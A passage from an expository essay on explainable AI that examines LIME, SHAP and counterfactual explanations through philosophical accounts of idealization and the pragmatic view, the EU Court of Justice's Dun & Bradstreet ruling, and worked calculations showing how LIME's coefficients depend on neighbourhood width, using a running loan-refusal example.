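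Elimination, however, tests only whether the named features are enough to produce the decision. An applicant who asks why the bank refused rather than approved also needs to know whether changing those features would reverse the decision. Suppose an explanation names only debt at the harsher bank, which refuses anyone with either factor. Removing the short job history leaves the score at 0.8, so the bank still refuses and the explanation passes. But paying off the debt would not get the applicant the loan, because the short job history is also enough for refusal.

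Anchors, the rules that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed two years after LIME, are designed in a way that comes close to meeting the probabilistic version of elimination, since an anchor must be enough, with high probability, to keep the prediction the same. LIME's objective has no such requirement and measures only how well a surrogate matches the model's outputs on average, so the surrogate can omit a feature that determines the prediction being explained.

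### Sullivan's verdict on current methods

Sullivan finds that LIME and SHAP fail as minimalist idealizations, at least if their purpose is to identify causes. They fail the map rule because they match the black-box model imperfectly. They may satisfy a probabilistic version of it, but even 80% agreement may be too little to show what caused a decision. Sullivan knew of no experiment that directly tests the elimination rule. The evidence comes from attacks such as those by Slack and colleagues, who made LIME and SHAP produce explanations that hid the most important feature. In such a case, a surrogate can match most of the model's outputs and still identify the wrong features, so an explanation may have to satisfy both rules.

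Part of this verdict seems too harsh. Map requires a match on every input, but a local surrogate is only meant to match the model near one input, just as the gas law is not meant to describe a dense gas. A successful attack shows that a dishonest bank could hide its reasons from LIME, but it does not show how often LIME misses an honest bank's reasons.

Despite these objections, Sullivan's main point holds. The comparison with science does not show that any particular surrogate succeeds, so someone has to test the surrogate on the decision in question. A tester with access to the model can check the effect of removing one omitted feature in a single run. Testing the rule in full takes many more runs, because features can mask one another. If an application has 20 features and LIME keeps six, the tester would have to remove 16,383 combinations of omitted features. Testing a sample of them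 would support only the probabilistic rule. The tester must also decide what to replace each removed value with, which is the difficulty Mittelstadt and colleagues found in LIME itself.

Sullivan argues that counterfactual explanations also idealize, even though the black-box model itself supplies the outputs, because they select a few of the many possible changes and imply that the others matter less. Whether the selection succeeds depends on its purpose. An applicant who wants to understand why a loan was refused can ignore how debt and employment affect each other in real life, provided that the model leaves out that interaction too. But an applicant who wants to get a loan next time needs advice that works in the world, so the method needs at least a rough causal model of the applicant's circumstances. Most methods for generating such advice do not aim to provide one, which Sullivan counts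 as a failure.

Explaining a decision and advising someone how to change it can also call for different answers. If race or sex made the biggest difference to a decision, an explanation must mention it, but advice on what to change cannot, so the advice could hide discrimination. Sullivan favours presenting such advice as a recommendation, so that nobody mistakes it for the reason behind the decision. Researchers sometimes make a related mistake by judging a method for giving advice on how well people understand the model afterwards, rather than on whether they can follow the advice.

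One remedy, which Sullivan suggests, is to use LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals together rather than rely on a single surrogate. Chemists similarly use two models of chemical bonds whose assumptions contradict each other, because each captures something the other misses. Using several methods might also make deception harder, because an attack designed for LIME did not work on SHAP, although one designed for SHAP did affect LIME. But someone would need a rule for combining conflicting results, and several explanations at once may overwhelm an applicant, so the approach probably suits auditors better. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) reviews philosophical accounts of explanation and finds that different types of explanation may suit different goals, which gives some support to using several methods.

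Local surrogates may also idealize in a way that philosophers have not yet described. Scientific idealizations usually ignore particulars to describe something general, while LIME distorts the model's general behaviour to describe one case. Sullivan allows for this possibility but insists that researchers would have to justify the new practice rather than simply declare it a success.

### Explanations that leave out the mechanism

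Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, defends simplified explanations by comparing them with the ones people give for their own decisions. If a council bans tall buildings, a resident can judge whether the ban was justified after hearing that the members believed it would protect the area's recreational facilities. Nobody demands scans of the members' brains. Zerilli thinks a neural network that takes over an official's job should face roughly the same standard, since people can follow the workings of a brain no better than those of a network.

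The argument relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A chess computer's next move is easier to predict by supposing that it knows the rules and wants to win than by tracing its code. For a model that scores prisoners up for parole, the "beliefs" would include generalizations it learned in training, perhaps that older prisoners with serious offences are high-risk. Zerilli does not think machines literally believe anything, but the description is worth using if it makes their behaviour easier to predict.

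Zerilli argues that such an explanation is often enough for judging whether a decision was justified, because it is brief and lets people predict what the system will do. Prediction is a check on the explanation, since someone who knows the factors that really produced a decision should be able to predict the same decision if the case came up again. Brevity matters because a person could predict a system perfectly by running a copy of it and still have no idea why it behaves as it does. Neither property requires the explanation to describe the system's inner workings, so it can be highly idealized.

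Zerilli imagines a tool that gives someone a high risk score because they have Hispanic heritage and a sibling with a conviction for union picketing. Knowing this would be enough to challenge the score in court, regardless of how the tool combines the two facts. The two-factor loan surrogate could also support a challenge. If the bank had recorded the applicant's debt wrongly, the surrogate's bar for debt would give the applicant enough reason to complain, even though the surrogate adds the factors and the model uses a conjunction.

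Zerilli says the predictions must be significantly better than chance, and no worse than those people could make from a human official's stated reasons. This is a low standard, and it depends on how chance is defined. The one-factor surrogate gets three of the four loan decisions right, but the bank approves three of the four variants, so someone who always guessed "approve" would do equally well. The comparison with officials may also set the standard too low, because an applicant can question an official whose reasons seem incomplete.

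Zerilli admits that short explanations sometimes fail. If many features contribute equally to a decision, a short list of them will not predict the model's behaviour and a complete list will be hard to read. Engineers who want to repair a fault may also need to know the mechanism. Sometimes people need background knowledge to interpret even a clear explanation. One system found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover, probably because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A doctor who learned this reason could judge the system's advice. If no such background knowledge exists, even a detailed account of the model may not show whether to trust its decision.

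Rudin raised a harder case about COMPAS, in which an explanation names race although the model uses only age and criminal history. Zerilli accepts that this explanation would mislead people to some extent, but still thinks it valuable if it predicts the scores, because it reveals that they correlate with race. That would help someone who wants to know whom the system disadvantages, but not someone who wants to know what to remove from the model, since the model doesn't use race.

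### A model of another model

Surrogates differ from idealized scientific models in what they are about, and Fleisher's argument does not remove this limit on the comparison. The gas law and the van der Waals equation are both about gases, so physicists can check either against an actual gas. A surrogate does not share a subject with the black-box model, because it is about that model. Páez concludes from this difference, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, that existing theories of idealization do not fit surrogates.

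Páez's toy surrogates are very simple models, such as short decision trees, that represent a black-box model's behaviour on all inputs. Scientists also use toy models, such as Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume. In one of Páez's examples, Bastani and colleagues extracted a decision tree from a random forest that sorted patients by their risk of diabetes. In two others, researchers trained short rules directly on data about patients and defendants, so those rules are closer to the readable models that Rudin recommends than to surrogates.

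Páez considers two kinds of idealization and rejects both. A Galilean idealization is a temporary simplification, which scientists intend to remove once they have better mathematics or faster computers. A surrogate doesn't fit this description, because if researchers kept adding detail to it, they would end up with the black-box model they were trying to explain.

The other kind, which Páez calls Aristotelian, is minimalist idealization in Strevens's sense. It must identify the true difference-makers, and in science there should be only one correct set of them. But many different surrogates can be equally accurate, so Páez concludes that there is no ground truth for them to capture. If this is right, Fleisher's comparison and Sullivan's tests both rest on a mistaken assumption.

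The loan example suggests that this conclusion goes too far. With K = 1, a surrogate that keeps debt fits exactly as well as one that keeps job history. Still, it is a fact that both factors made a difference to the refusal, and anyone who can run the model can discover it. Both surrogates fail elimination, so their equal accuracy shows only that accuracy is the wrong test. At the harsher bank, an explanation that names debt and one that names job history both pass because either factor was enough for refusal, which is itself a fact about the model. The same puzzle arises outside machine learning, as when two stones hit a window together, each with enough force to break it.

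Páez proposes treating surrogates as tools. A person understands a model if they can use it successfully and work out what it would do in other circumstances, and a good surrogate helps them do this. Páez also thinks people need this general understanding before a local explanation can help them. Changing one input at a time reveals separate correlations, whereas a decision tree shows how the features work together.

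Some of this applies to the loan, since an applicant who already knows that the bank refuses only people with both factors can interpret LIME's two equal bars more easily. But to understand one refusal, the applicant needs to know only how the model treats a few similar applications. A good local explanation can show that without a surrogate for the whole model.

In recent work, Oh and Jin also warn against treating a surrogate as a model of the world. They object to Sullivan's phrase "model-model" for the link between surrogate and black box, because it places the two at the same level and suggests that both represent the phenomenon. They prefer "model-of-model", which makes clear that the surrogate is one step further from the phenomenon. They accept that idealizations can be valuable without being accurate, but think this justifies only hypotheses about how a phenomenon might work, and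 only with outside support.

Oh, one of these two researchers, had earlier made a more optimistic case. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh 2024) argued that approximate explanations can produce scientific knowledge if they have "bounded factivity", meaning that they are true within limits that researchers state openly and test. Human experts often make reliable judgements and then give reasons that do not match what they attended to, and people trust them because of their record. The argument excludes explanation methods that do no better than random guessing, which Oh notes include many popular ones, citing research by Bilodeau and colleagues. The two researchers' later paper still requires outside evidence but is stricter about what scientists may conclude. *Skepticism about Post-hoc Explainability and Idealized Models* (Knoks and Raleigh 2025) also addresses the comparison with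 idealized models.

Stating their limits openly would make surrogates more like the ideal gas law. A physicist can look up the pressures at which the law fails, but an applicant shown a chart with two bars isn't told where the surrogate fails. Páez therefore requires that a helpful toy surrogate approximate the model reasonably well and that researchers test whether its intended users can understand it.

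## The view that interpretability depends on the person and the purpose

Unlike the applicant, a developer at the bank could find out in minutes where the surrogate fails. From such differences, some philosophers conclude that an explanation is interpretable only to a particular person for a particular purpose, and that people should judge it by what it enables that person to do, a position known as the pragmatic view.

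Fleisher calls a model interpretable if its stakeholders can understand it, and explainable if it comes with an explanation that enables them to understand why it made a decision. The stakeholders are its developers, the organisations that use it and, most importantly, the people its decisions affect. The bank's model might therefore be interpretable to its developer but not to the applicant, who would need an added explanation.

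### Understanding before explanation

Páez argued in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) that researchers had been working in the wrong order, and that they should first decide what it means for a person to understand a model and then look for whatever produces that understanding.

Philosophers of science usually require an explanation to be true, and Páez thinks nobody can meet that standard for an opaque model. But people can gain understanding from representations that are not strictly true. A subway map distorts distances and the positions of tunnels so that passengers can read it, though it must still show the right lines and stations. Páez calls such representations "true enough", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, and whether one is true enough depends on its purpose.

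Páez also points out that physics students can eventually master the best explanations in their field, whereas a doctor or parole officer who uses a model will not become a computer scientist. A surrogate must therefore also suit its users' knowledge and the time they have. Even then, two people given the same explanation may reasonably disagree about whether to trust the model, because they have different goals and attitudes to risk.

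In a later chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez proposes replacing "explainable AI" with "understandable AI". Páez is responding to Erasmus and colleagues, who hold that a complete list of a network's weights explains its output. Páez objects that the kind of explanation they have in mind relies on general laws, while the weights describe a single custom-made model. Páez also claims that nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers. This is doubtful because, as Zednik (2019) notes in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, developers typically have access to the weights.

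Páez treats understanding a model as the ability to use it successfully, which may include repairing it, profiting from it or gaming it. Researchers can test this ability by watching what people do, but no single test works for everyone.

Páez concludes that local methods help developers but are of limited use to other people, because they show which features mattered but not why. But if an explanation's success depends on the user's purpose, this cannot be true of every user. An applicant who wants to know whether waiting a year would help can find out from the effect of a longer job history, even without knowing the reason for that effect.

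### Who needs to know what

Zednik uses a loan model to show how much people's questions differ. A bank teller needs to know the model's inputs and outputs, for example that dates of birth must be entered as year, month, day. A colleague who decides on loans needs to know that a score of 0.794 means high risk. An examiner may ask whether the model has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk, and an applicant may ask which facts about them led to a refusal. Developers who have to change the model also need to know how it turns inputs into outputs.

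Zednik argues that many of these people should look outside the model rather than inside it, because their why-questions are about regularities in the world that the model has learned, such as a link between income and repayment. A surrogate may show that the model relies on income, but someone must check separately that income is in fact linked to repayment.

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, turn the pragmatic view into a general definition of explainability. They define a prediction as explainable to an audience to the extent that an explainer can give them information that lets them draw the conclusions they need for a given purpose. In one example, Mo understands his fridge well enough to keep food fresh, but when it breaks he needs Jill, who understands it well enough to repair it. They treat explaining as an act of communication, which fits Miller's finding that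 explanations are social.

Anyone who calls a system explainable should therefore be ready to say who will explain it, to whom, and for what purpose. Nyrup and Robinson apply this to a model that predicts from brain scans whether patients with brain injuries will regain consciousness. It was 88% accurate on data from outside the original sample, and its developers reported "good interpretability" because the model could reassure physicians and scientists about the significance of different predictors. That may help a scientist who studies recovery, but a family deciding whether to withdraw life support might need to know how often the model is wrong about patients like their relative.

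The philosopher Oliver Buchholz applies similar reasoning to the choice of method. He argues that one should first settle what needs explaining, to whom and why, and then rate a method by how well it serves that end. Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup* (2026) describes a revision of Nyrup and Robinson's framework that draws on research into AI literacy and treats explanation as a goal-directed activity.

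### The explanation game

David Watson and Luciano Floridi made the pragmatic view precise enough to score explanations. Their explanation game, which also forms a chapter of Watson (2021), in *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, has two players who cooperate. An inquirer wants to understand one prediction, and an explainer, who can run the model on any input, tries to help. A round goes as follows:

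1. The inquirer states a foil, the terms in which they want an answer and the actions they are considering. They also list possible reasons for the prediction, how likely each one seems, and how good or bad each action would be if that reason were the true one.
2. The explainer translates the model's inputs into the inquirer's terms. This may mean merging features, dropping some or adding others from outside the model.
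3. The explainer fits a surrogate to the model in those terms.
4. The inquirer asks what-if questions about the surrogate until they feel able to answer such questions themselves.
5. The players score the explanation for accuracy, simplicity and relevance.

They can then change the foil, the terms or the type of surrogate and play again. If $f$ is the black-box model, $g$ the surrogate and $h$ the inquirer's own idea of how the surrogate behaves, the scores are

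$$\text{inaccuracy}=R(g,f)\qquad \text{complexity}=R(h,g)\qquad \text{relevance}=\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,C)\mid E\bigr]$$

$R(g,f)$ is the average error when the surrogate predicts the model, and $R(h,g)$ is the average error when the inquirer predicts the surrogate. In the last formula, $a$ is an action, $C$ is the reason for the prediction, $u$ is the value of the action given that reason, and $E$ is the evidence the explanation provides. Relevance is the value the inquirer expects from their best action after hearing the explanation.

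LIME measures complexity by counting features. In the explanation game, complexity depends on the mistakes the inquirer makes, so the same surrogate can be simple for a banker and complex for an applicant. LIME's objective also has no term for relevance.

The players may set limits on all three scores. They also discard any explanation if another does better on at least one score and no worse on the rest. The remaining explanations form a Pareto frontier, where improving one score means worsening another, and the inquirer chooses among them. Watson and Floridi prove that the players will almost surely reach this frontier if the surrogates are not too flexible, the what-if questions have definite answers and the inquirer is rational. Finding good terms is the hardest step, since a model with 20 features has more than a million possible subsets of features.

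Watson and Floridi use the example of a bank that lends only to people who are white or wealthy to show why relevance needs its own score. The bank refuses a poor black woman. "Because you are poor" and "because you are black" are equally simple, and each correctly predicts the bank's decision for three of the four kinds of applicant. But if she is deciding whether to sue, only the second is useful, because it suggests that she may have a case. A method that considers only accuracy and simplicity could return either one.

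Watson later built a version of SHAP that takes account of what people want. In one test, two people with identical medical records want to lower their risk of diabetes, one without eating fewer carbohydrates and the other without eating less fat. The method gives them different explanations of the same prediction.

The game requires its inquirer to list probabilities and values for every possibility, which few applicants could do. Watson and Floridi reply that the game is an idealization, that ranking the outcomes may be enough, and that people and software could play the roles together. A refused applicant does usually know the foil and at least some of the available next steps, which is more than LIME requires.

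### Three explanations of one refusal

In the loan example, the bank refuses only people who have both high debt and a short job history. An applicant, an auditor and a developer could each need a different explanation of the same refusal.

| | Applicant | Auditor | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Reapply, contest the refusal or give up | Accept the model or demand changes | Keep, repair or retrain the model |
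| Comparison | Approval | Decisions about other groups | The score the developer expected |
| Terms | Facts the applicant knows | Includes traits that the model may not use | The model's own variables |
| Useful explanation | Either moderate debt or a longer job history would have brought approval | The model refuses more women than men because of gaps in employment | The combination of the two factors adds 0.6 to the score |

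Suppose the applicant cannot reduce their debt but will have a long job history in a year. They value approval at 10 and the effort of reapplying at −2, and think there is a 50% chance that the longer job history would be enough. Reapplying is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3.

If the bank names only the short job history, the applicant's estimate might rise to 90%, which makes reapplying worth 7. If the bank names only the debt, the estimate might fall to 10%. Reapplying is then worth −1, so the applicant gives up, which is worth 0. The two explanations are equally simple, and each would predict three of the bank's four decisions correctly, but the first has a relevance of 7 and the second has a relevance of 0. The explanation in the table is slightly more complex, but it predicts all four decisions and makes the applicant certain, so its relevance is 8.

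The auditor has to look beyond this applicant. Suppose 40% of women with high debt have a short job history, compared with 20% of men with high debt, because more women have taken career breaks. The bank will refuse these women at twice the rate of the men, even though its model does not use sex. A surrogate that uses only the model's inputs cannot reveal this. The explainer has to add sex from other data, which may introduce new errors.

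The developer may care most about the interaction between debt and job history. To decide whether this interaction is a fault, the developer would need to see whether the pattern fits many past borrowers or only a few unusual ones. The applicant could choose correctly without knowing any of this.

### What the Court of Justice requires

The pragmatic view does not determine whose purpose should count when a bank and an applicant want different things. A court can settle that for a particular kind of decision, as the Court of Justice of the European Union did in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month.

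Dun & Bradstreet had sent the customer a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found that this did not let her understand how the company arrived at the score. Another court, in Vienna, then had to decide what the company must disclose. Its expert wanted the customer to get her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges behind those values. The expert also wanted her to get a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the information.

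The Vienna court referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which began with the purpose of the explanation. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people may express their view of an automated decision and contest it. To do this, they need a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. A company must provide this explanation even if its system is complicated.

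The explanation must let people understand which of their data the company used and, according to the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, "how they have been used". The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the competing interests. Zednik had read the regulation more narrowly, as covering the factors behind a decision but not how the system calculates it.

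The judgment does not discuss LIME, but a list of LIME weights would probably not be enough by itself. The list is short and most people can read it, but the law requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied, and the bank's model does not add up two factors as the surrogate does. A sparse list can also leave out data that the model used, as the one-factor surrogate leaves out job history.

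The bank could list all the data separately, but the applicant would still not know what would have changed the result. Two equal bars are hardly more informative than "equal weighting", because the harsher bank, where either factor is enough for refusal, would produce them too. A bank could solve this by running altered applications through its model and reporting which ones it would have approved. That would be much closer to what the judges suggested, but the applicant would then rely on counterfactuals rather than on LIME's weights.

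### Whether a pleasing falsehood could count

A possible objection to judging interpretability by usefulness is that a bank could then tell applicants whatever keeps them happy. The phone customer's case comes close to this. According to the Vienna court, the score she received showed very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had found her not creditworthy. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that if the two results did differ, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it obtained the actual one.

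Pragmatists answer that explanations aim at understanding, and that understanding requires truth. An applicant who is satisfied with an explanation but draws the wrong conclusions from it has not understood the refusal. Nyrup and Robinson compare misleading explanations to lies. A lie works only because people generally assume that others are trying to tell the truth, and a misleading explanation similarly exploits the assumption that explanations improve understanding.

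It is less clear how strict the condition should be. Páez discusses a person who blames vandals for a house fire caused by faulty wiring. That person plainly does not understand why the house burned down. But an engineer who uses Newtonian physics, which is strictly false, can still understand why a bridge collapsed. Some philosophers therefore require only the central claims to be true. In Páez's later chapter, the test is whether the person can use the information successfully. This suggests that a falsehood is harmless to the applicant only if it does not affect the conclusions they will act on.

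The explanation game does not guarantee this. Suppose the harsher bank refuses the same applicant and gives only the short job history as the reason. Used as a rule for predicting refusals, this explanation again gets three of four decisions right. If the applicant again becomes 90% confident, the relevance is still 7, but reapplying in a year will fail because high debt alone is enough for the bank to refuse. The true explanation, that either factor alone leads to refusal, has a relevance of 0 because it can only save the applicant the effort of reapplying.

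A misleading explanation that gives an applicant false hope scores well because relevance depends on what the inquirer expects to gain, not on what they will gain. A strict limit on inaccuracy would rule out this explanation, but a limit that allows one error in four would not. It would be safer for the explainer to run the model with the exact change the applicant plans to make.

### Whether people need interpretability at all

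The philosopher Maya Krishnan raises a different objection. People usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination, and there may be other ways to achieve these ends. Interpretability is therefore only one possible solution, and Krishnan thinks that mistaking its absence for the problem itself discourages people from looking for others. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (2023) also starts from the question of why anyone needs explainability.

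Nyrup and Robinson describe a case that supports Krishnan's view. Sendak and colleagues built a tool that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians wanted to know what data the model used, how the developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. They were not interested in the cause of a patient's sepsis, because the treatment would be the same whatever the cause. The developers also built trust by involving clinicians in the project.

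Nyrup and Robinson could reply that these facts are a kind of explanation, since they let clinicians draw the conclusions they need. That reply makes the dispute partly about what "explanation" means, but it also makes their definition very broad. Páez warns that the word loses its meaning if it covers anything that helps people understand a model.

Krishnan's argument is strongest for the auditor, who can test for discrimination by submitting applications and comparing the results, as Bordt and colleagues proposed. It is weaker for the applicant. European law also gives people a right to human intervention, so an official could reassess the application, perhaps more fairly, without explaining the model. But the Court of Justice held that people who cannot understand the reasons for a decision cannot fully use their right to contest it. An applicant who does not know that job history mattered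 may not think to tell the official that illness caused the gap in their employment.

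## How much a surrogate reveals about the model

In the loan example, LIME gave debt and job history a weight of 0.5 each. With a narrower or wider neighbourhood, it would have given different numbers for the same model and application. Anyone who wants to learn about the bank's model from the two bars has to know how wide the neighbourhood was.

### One refusal, several weights

Suppose each removed feature multiplies a copy's weight in the regression by $q$, where $q<1$. The unchanged application has weight 1, the two copies missing one feature each have weight $q$, and the copy missing both has weight $q^2$. The earlier calculation used $q=0.5$.

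By weight, a short job history is then equally common among the variants with high debt and those without it. This makes the least-squares fit easy. The surrogate's coefficient on debt is the weighted average score with high debt minus the weighted average score without it:

$$w=\frac{0.9+0.2q}{1+q}-\frac{0.2q+0.1q^2}{q+q^2}=\frac{0.7+0.1q}{1+q}$$

The coefficient on job history is the same. The result is a weighted average of the two effects of high debt, 0.7 with a short job history and 0.1 with a long one. The weights are $1/(1+q)$ on the larger effect and $q/(1+q)$ on the smaller.

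| $q$ | Coefficient | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.7 | How much does high debt add to the score of someone with a short job history? |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | How much does it add on average if two thirds of people have a short job history? |
| 1 | 0.4 | How much does it add on average if half of people do? |

An applicant considering paying off debt needs the figure of 0.7, because their job history will still be short. Subtracting 0.7 from 0.9 gives 0.2, which is exactly the model's score once the debt is paid off.

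SHAP also gives debt a share of 0.4 when the baseline is an applicant with neither factor, because debt comes first in half of the possible orders. The two methods do not always match. With three features, equal weighting gives a quarter of the weight to each of the four combinations of the other two features, while the Shapley value gives a third to "both present", a third to "both absent" and a sixth to each mixed combination.

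At the harsher bank, where either factor is enough for refusal, the same calculation gives $(0.1+0.7q)/(1+q)$. The coefficient is 0.1 for a very narrow neighbourhood, 0.3 at $q=0.5$ and 0.4 with equal weights. So with equal weights, LIME shows two bars of 0.4 at both banks, although changing one factor would bring approval at the first bank but not at the harsher one. Running LIME at several widths would reveal the difference, because as the neighbourhood widens, the coefficient falls at the first bank and rises at the harsher one.

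The software's default neighbourhood for tables is wide. At the width that Garreau and von Luxburg report, a copy that differs from the application in every feature still has about half the weight of an unchanged copy, regardless of the number of features. For two features, $q$ is about 0.72, which gives a coefficient of 0.45.

The default of four ranges per column lowers the coefficient further. LIME picks each range equally often, so three quarters of the copies have a debt outside the applicant's range. If the model treats those three ranges alike, the coefficient is $(0.7+0.3q)/(1+3q)$, or about 0.29. The applicant would see bars less than half as long as the effect they care about.

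### The general formula

Garreau and von Luxburg worked out which coefficients tabular LIME approaches as the number of copies grows. Their result holds for any model with bounded outputs, provided that LIME keeps all the features and applies no penalty. With $d$ features and $p$ ranges per feature, the coefficient of feature $j$ is

$$\beta_j=c^{-d}\left\{\frac{-pc}{pc-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\pi f(x)]+\frac{p^2c^2}{pc-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\pi z_j f(x)]\right\},\qquad c=\frac{1}{p}+\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{p}\Bigr)q$$

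Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for a random copy and $\pi$ is the copy's weight. The term $z_j$ is 1 if the copy's value lies in the same range as the applicant's and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all copies. The formula looks forbidding, but some algebra turns it into the rule from the loan example:

$$\beta_j=\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(x)\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(x)\mid z_j=0]$$

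$\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the weighted average, so LIME's coefficient is the average output for copies inside the applicant's range minus the average output for copies outside it.

A feature that the model doesn't use gets a coefficient of zero in the surrogate, apart from sampling noise. If the model is linear, each surrogate coefficient is proportional to the model's coefficient for the same feature, but the constant of proportionality depends on the ranges and can be zero.

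Suppose a bank's score rises by 0.01 for every £1,000 of debt, debts are spread evenly between zero and £50,000, and an applicant owes £26,000. If the surrogate divides debt into four ranges, the average debt is £31,250 in the applicant's range and about £22,900 in the other three, so the surrogate's coefficient for debt is 0.08. With five ranges, both averages are £25,000 and the coefficient is zero, even though the bank's model hasn't changed. In one of Garreau and von Luxburg's experiments on a linear model with ten features, increasing the number of ranges from four to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

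The zero here is correct for what LIME measures, because a debt in the middle range is, on average, no worse than one outside it. But an applicant would probably take the missing bar to mean that debt did not matter.

Two nearly identical people may also get very different explanations if the edge of a range falls between them, while everyone whose values fall in the same ranges gets the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. With four ranges, one edge is at £25,000. Someone who owes £25,100 gets a coefficient of 0.08, and someone who owes £24,900 gets −0.08.

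A coefficient can also change sign with the width of the neighbourhood. Suppose high debt raises the score by 0.1 for people with a short job history but lowers it by 0.3 for people with a long one, perhaps because the model has learned that their debts are mostly mortgages. If $q$ is the weight of the second group relative to the first, the coefficient is $(0.1-0.3q)/(1+q)$, which is positive when $q$ is below one third and negative when it is above. Garreau and von Luxburg found such a reversal in a model trained on wine data, and call it worrying because a user would draw opposite conclusions from the two widths.

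An earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), studied a simplified version of LIME that measures distance between the actual values rather than counting changed ranges. For the model $10x_1-10x_2$, in which both features matter equally, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1 at a width of 1. At a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. Their later formula shows that this cannot happen to a linear model under the software's own weighting, where the width has no effect on the coefficients.

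### Why the narrowest neighbourhood is not always the best

The applicant needs the figure for a very narrow neighbourhood, but if the width is too small, the surrogate's coefficients can all be zero. This happened at a width of 0.1 in *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022), in a test on a random forest that classifies wines. Increasing the width from LIME's setting of 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features.

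The zeros arise because LIME generates its copies without regard to the width and only weights them afterwards. With a very small width, almost all the weight falls on the unchanged case, which alone can't be used to estimate the effect of a change. Garreau and von Luxburg also write that the coefficients go to zero as the width shrinks, but that does not follow from their formula, which gives 0.7 in the loan example. The zeros seem to come from the software's ridge penalty, which is negligible at ordinary widths but dominates when the altered copies have almost no weight.

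Gaudel and colleagues proposed a variant, s-LIME, that generates the copies close to the case from the start. They tested it on models whose important features they knew. For a logistic regression on the COMPAS data, s-LIME found all of these features, while LIME found 52% on average. The average R² rose from 0.42 to 1.00. The gain in features found is a real improvement, but the gain in R² is less impressive than it looks because any smooth function is nearly straight in a small enough region.

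However, the variant fails on random forests and decision trees if the neighbourhood is very small. These models' outputs change in steps, so tiny changes to the input usually have no effect and every coefficient is zero. Even for a neural network, no single neighbourhood width was best. In three cases that Gaudel and colleagues plotted, the best widths differed by a factor of up to 200.

Sampling noise is easier to deal with. In the loan example with equal weights, the estimate of the 0.4 coefficient would typically be off by about 0.03 with 100 random copies and by about 0.004 with 5,000. Sokol and colleagues traced some of the noise in tabular LIME to the step where it draws a random value to turn a range back into a number. They suggest avoiding that step by altering the original values first and translating them into ranges afterwards. Fixing the random seed makes every run identical,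 but it hides the noise without reducing it. A stable explanation can still be the wrong one for its reader, as when LIME returns 0.29 every time to an applicant who needs 0.7.

### Why different methods disagree

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, all fit a linear function to the model near one case. The methods differ in which points they count as near and how they measure error. LIME and SHAP both switch off combinations of features and compare the outputs, but they weight the combinations differently. Other methods use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input. Some calculate it at the case itself, while others average it over random nearby points or along a line from a blank input to the case.

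Some explanation methods give more similar results than their descriptions suggest. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that for smooth image models, LIME's weight for a patch resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients, which are computed by averaging the model's gradients along a straight line from a baseline image to the input.

Han and colleagues also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $d(f,G)$ be the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate in the family $G$ can achieve over all inputs to the model $f$. However accurate a surrogate from $G$ is in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f,G)$.

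In the loan model, the effect of debt differs by 0.6 between people with short and long job histories, but a linear surrogate has to treat the two effects as equal. Even if it spreads the resulting error evenly over the four variants, it is off by 0.15 on each. The surrogate with equal weights, $-0.05+0.4\cdot\text{debt}+0.4\cdot\text{history}$, does this. The surrogate for a very narrow neighbourhood, $-0.5+0.7\cdot\text{debt}+0.7\cdot\text{history}$, is exact for the application and for either single change, but it gives a person with neither factor a score of −0.5, which is off by 0.6.

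Which explanation is best therefore depends on which neighbourhood matters. Han and colleagues report that different methods often disagree about the same prediction in practice, which Krishna and colleagues call the disagreement problem, and that practitioners fall back on rules of thumb such as personal preference. The coefficients of 0.7 and 0.4 show that two methods can disagree without either being wrong. A practitioner should not choose between them without asking which changes the applicant might make.

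Han and colleagues suggest a minimum test for choosing a method, which is whether it can return the model when the model is simple enough to belong to the family of surrogates. Tabular LIME with ranges fails this test for the applicant who owes £26,000. The bank's model is a straight line with a slope of 0.01 per £1,000, but LIME returns 0.08 or zero, depending on the number of ranges. Han and colleagues also point out that implementations of LIME do not seem to set aside copies to check the fit, so a surrogate may match the copies used to build it better than it matches other copies.

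Bilodeau and colleagues published impossibility theorems for feature attribution in 2024. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) summarise the finding as showing that attributions often fail to test properties of a model in general settings. The two banks show how this can happen, because SHAP gives debt and job history 0.4 each at both. If the two kinds of bank were equally common, an applicant who used these shares to guess whether one change would be enough would do no better than chance.

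### What an explanation adds to the prediction

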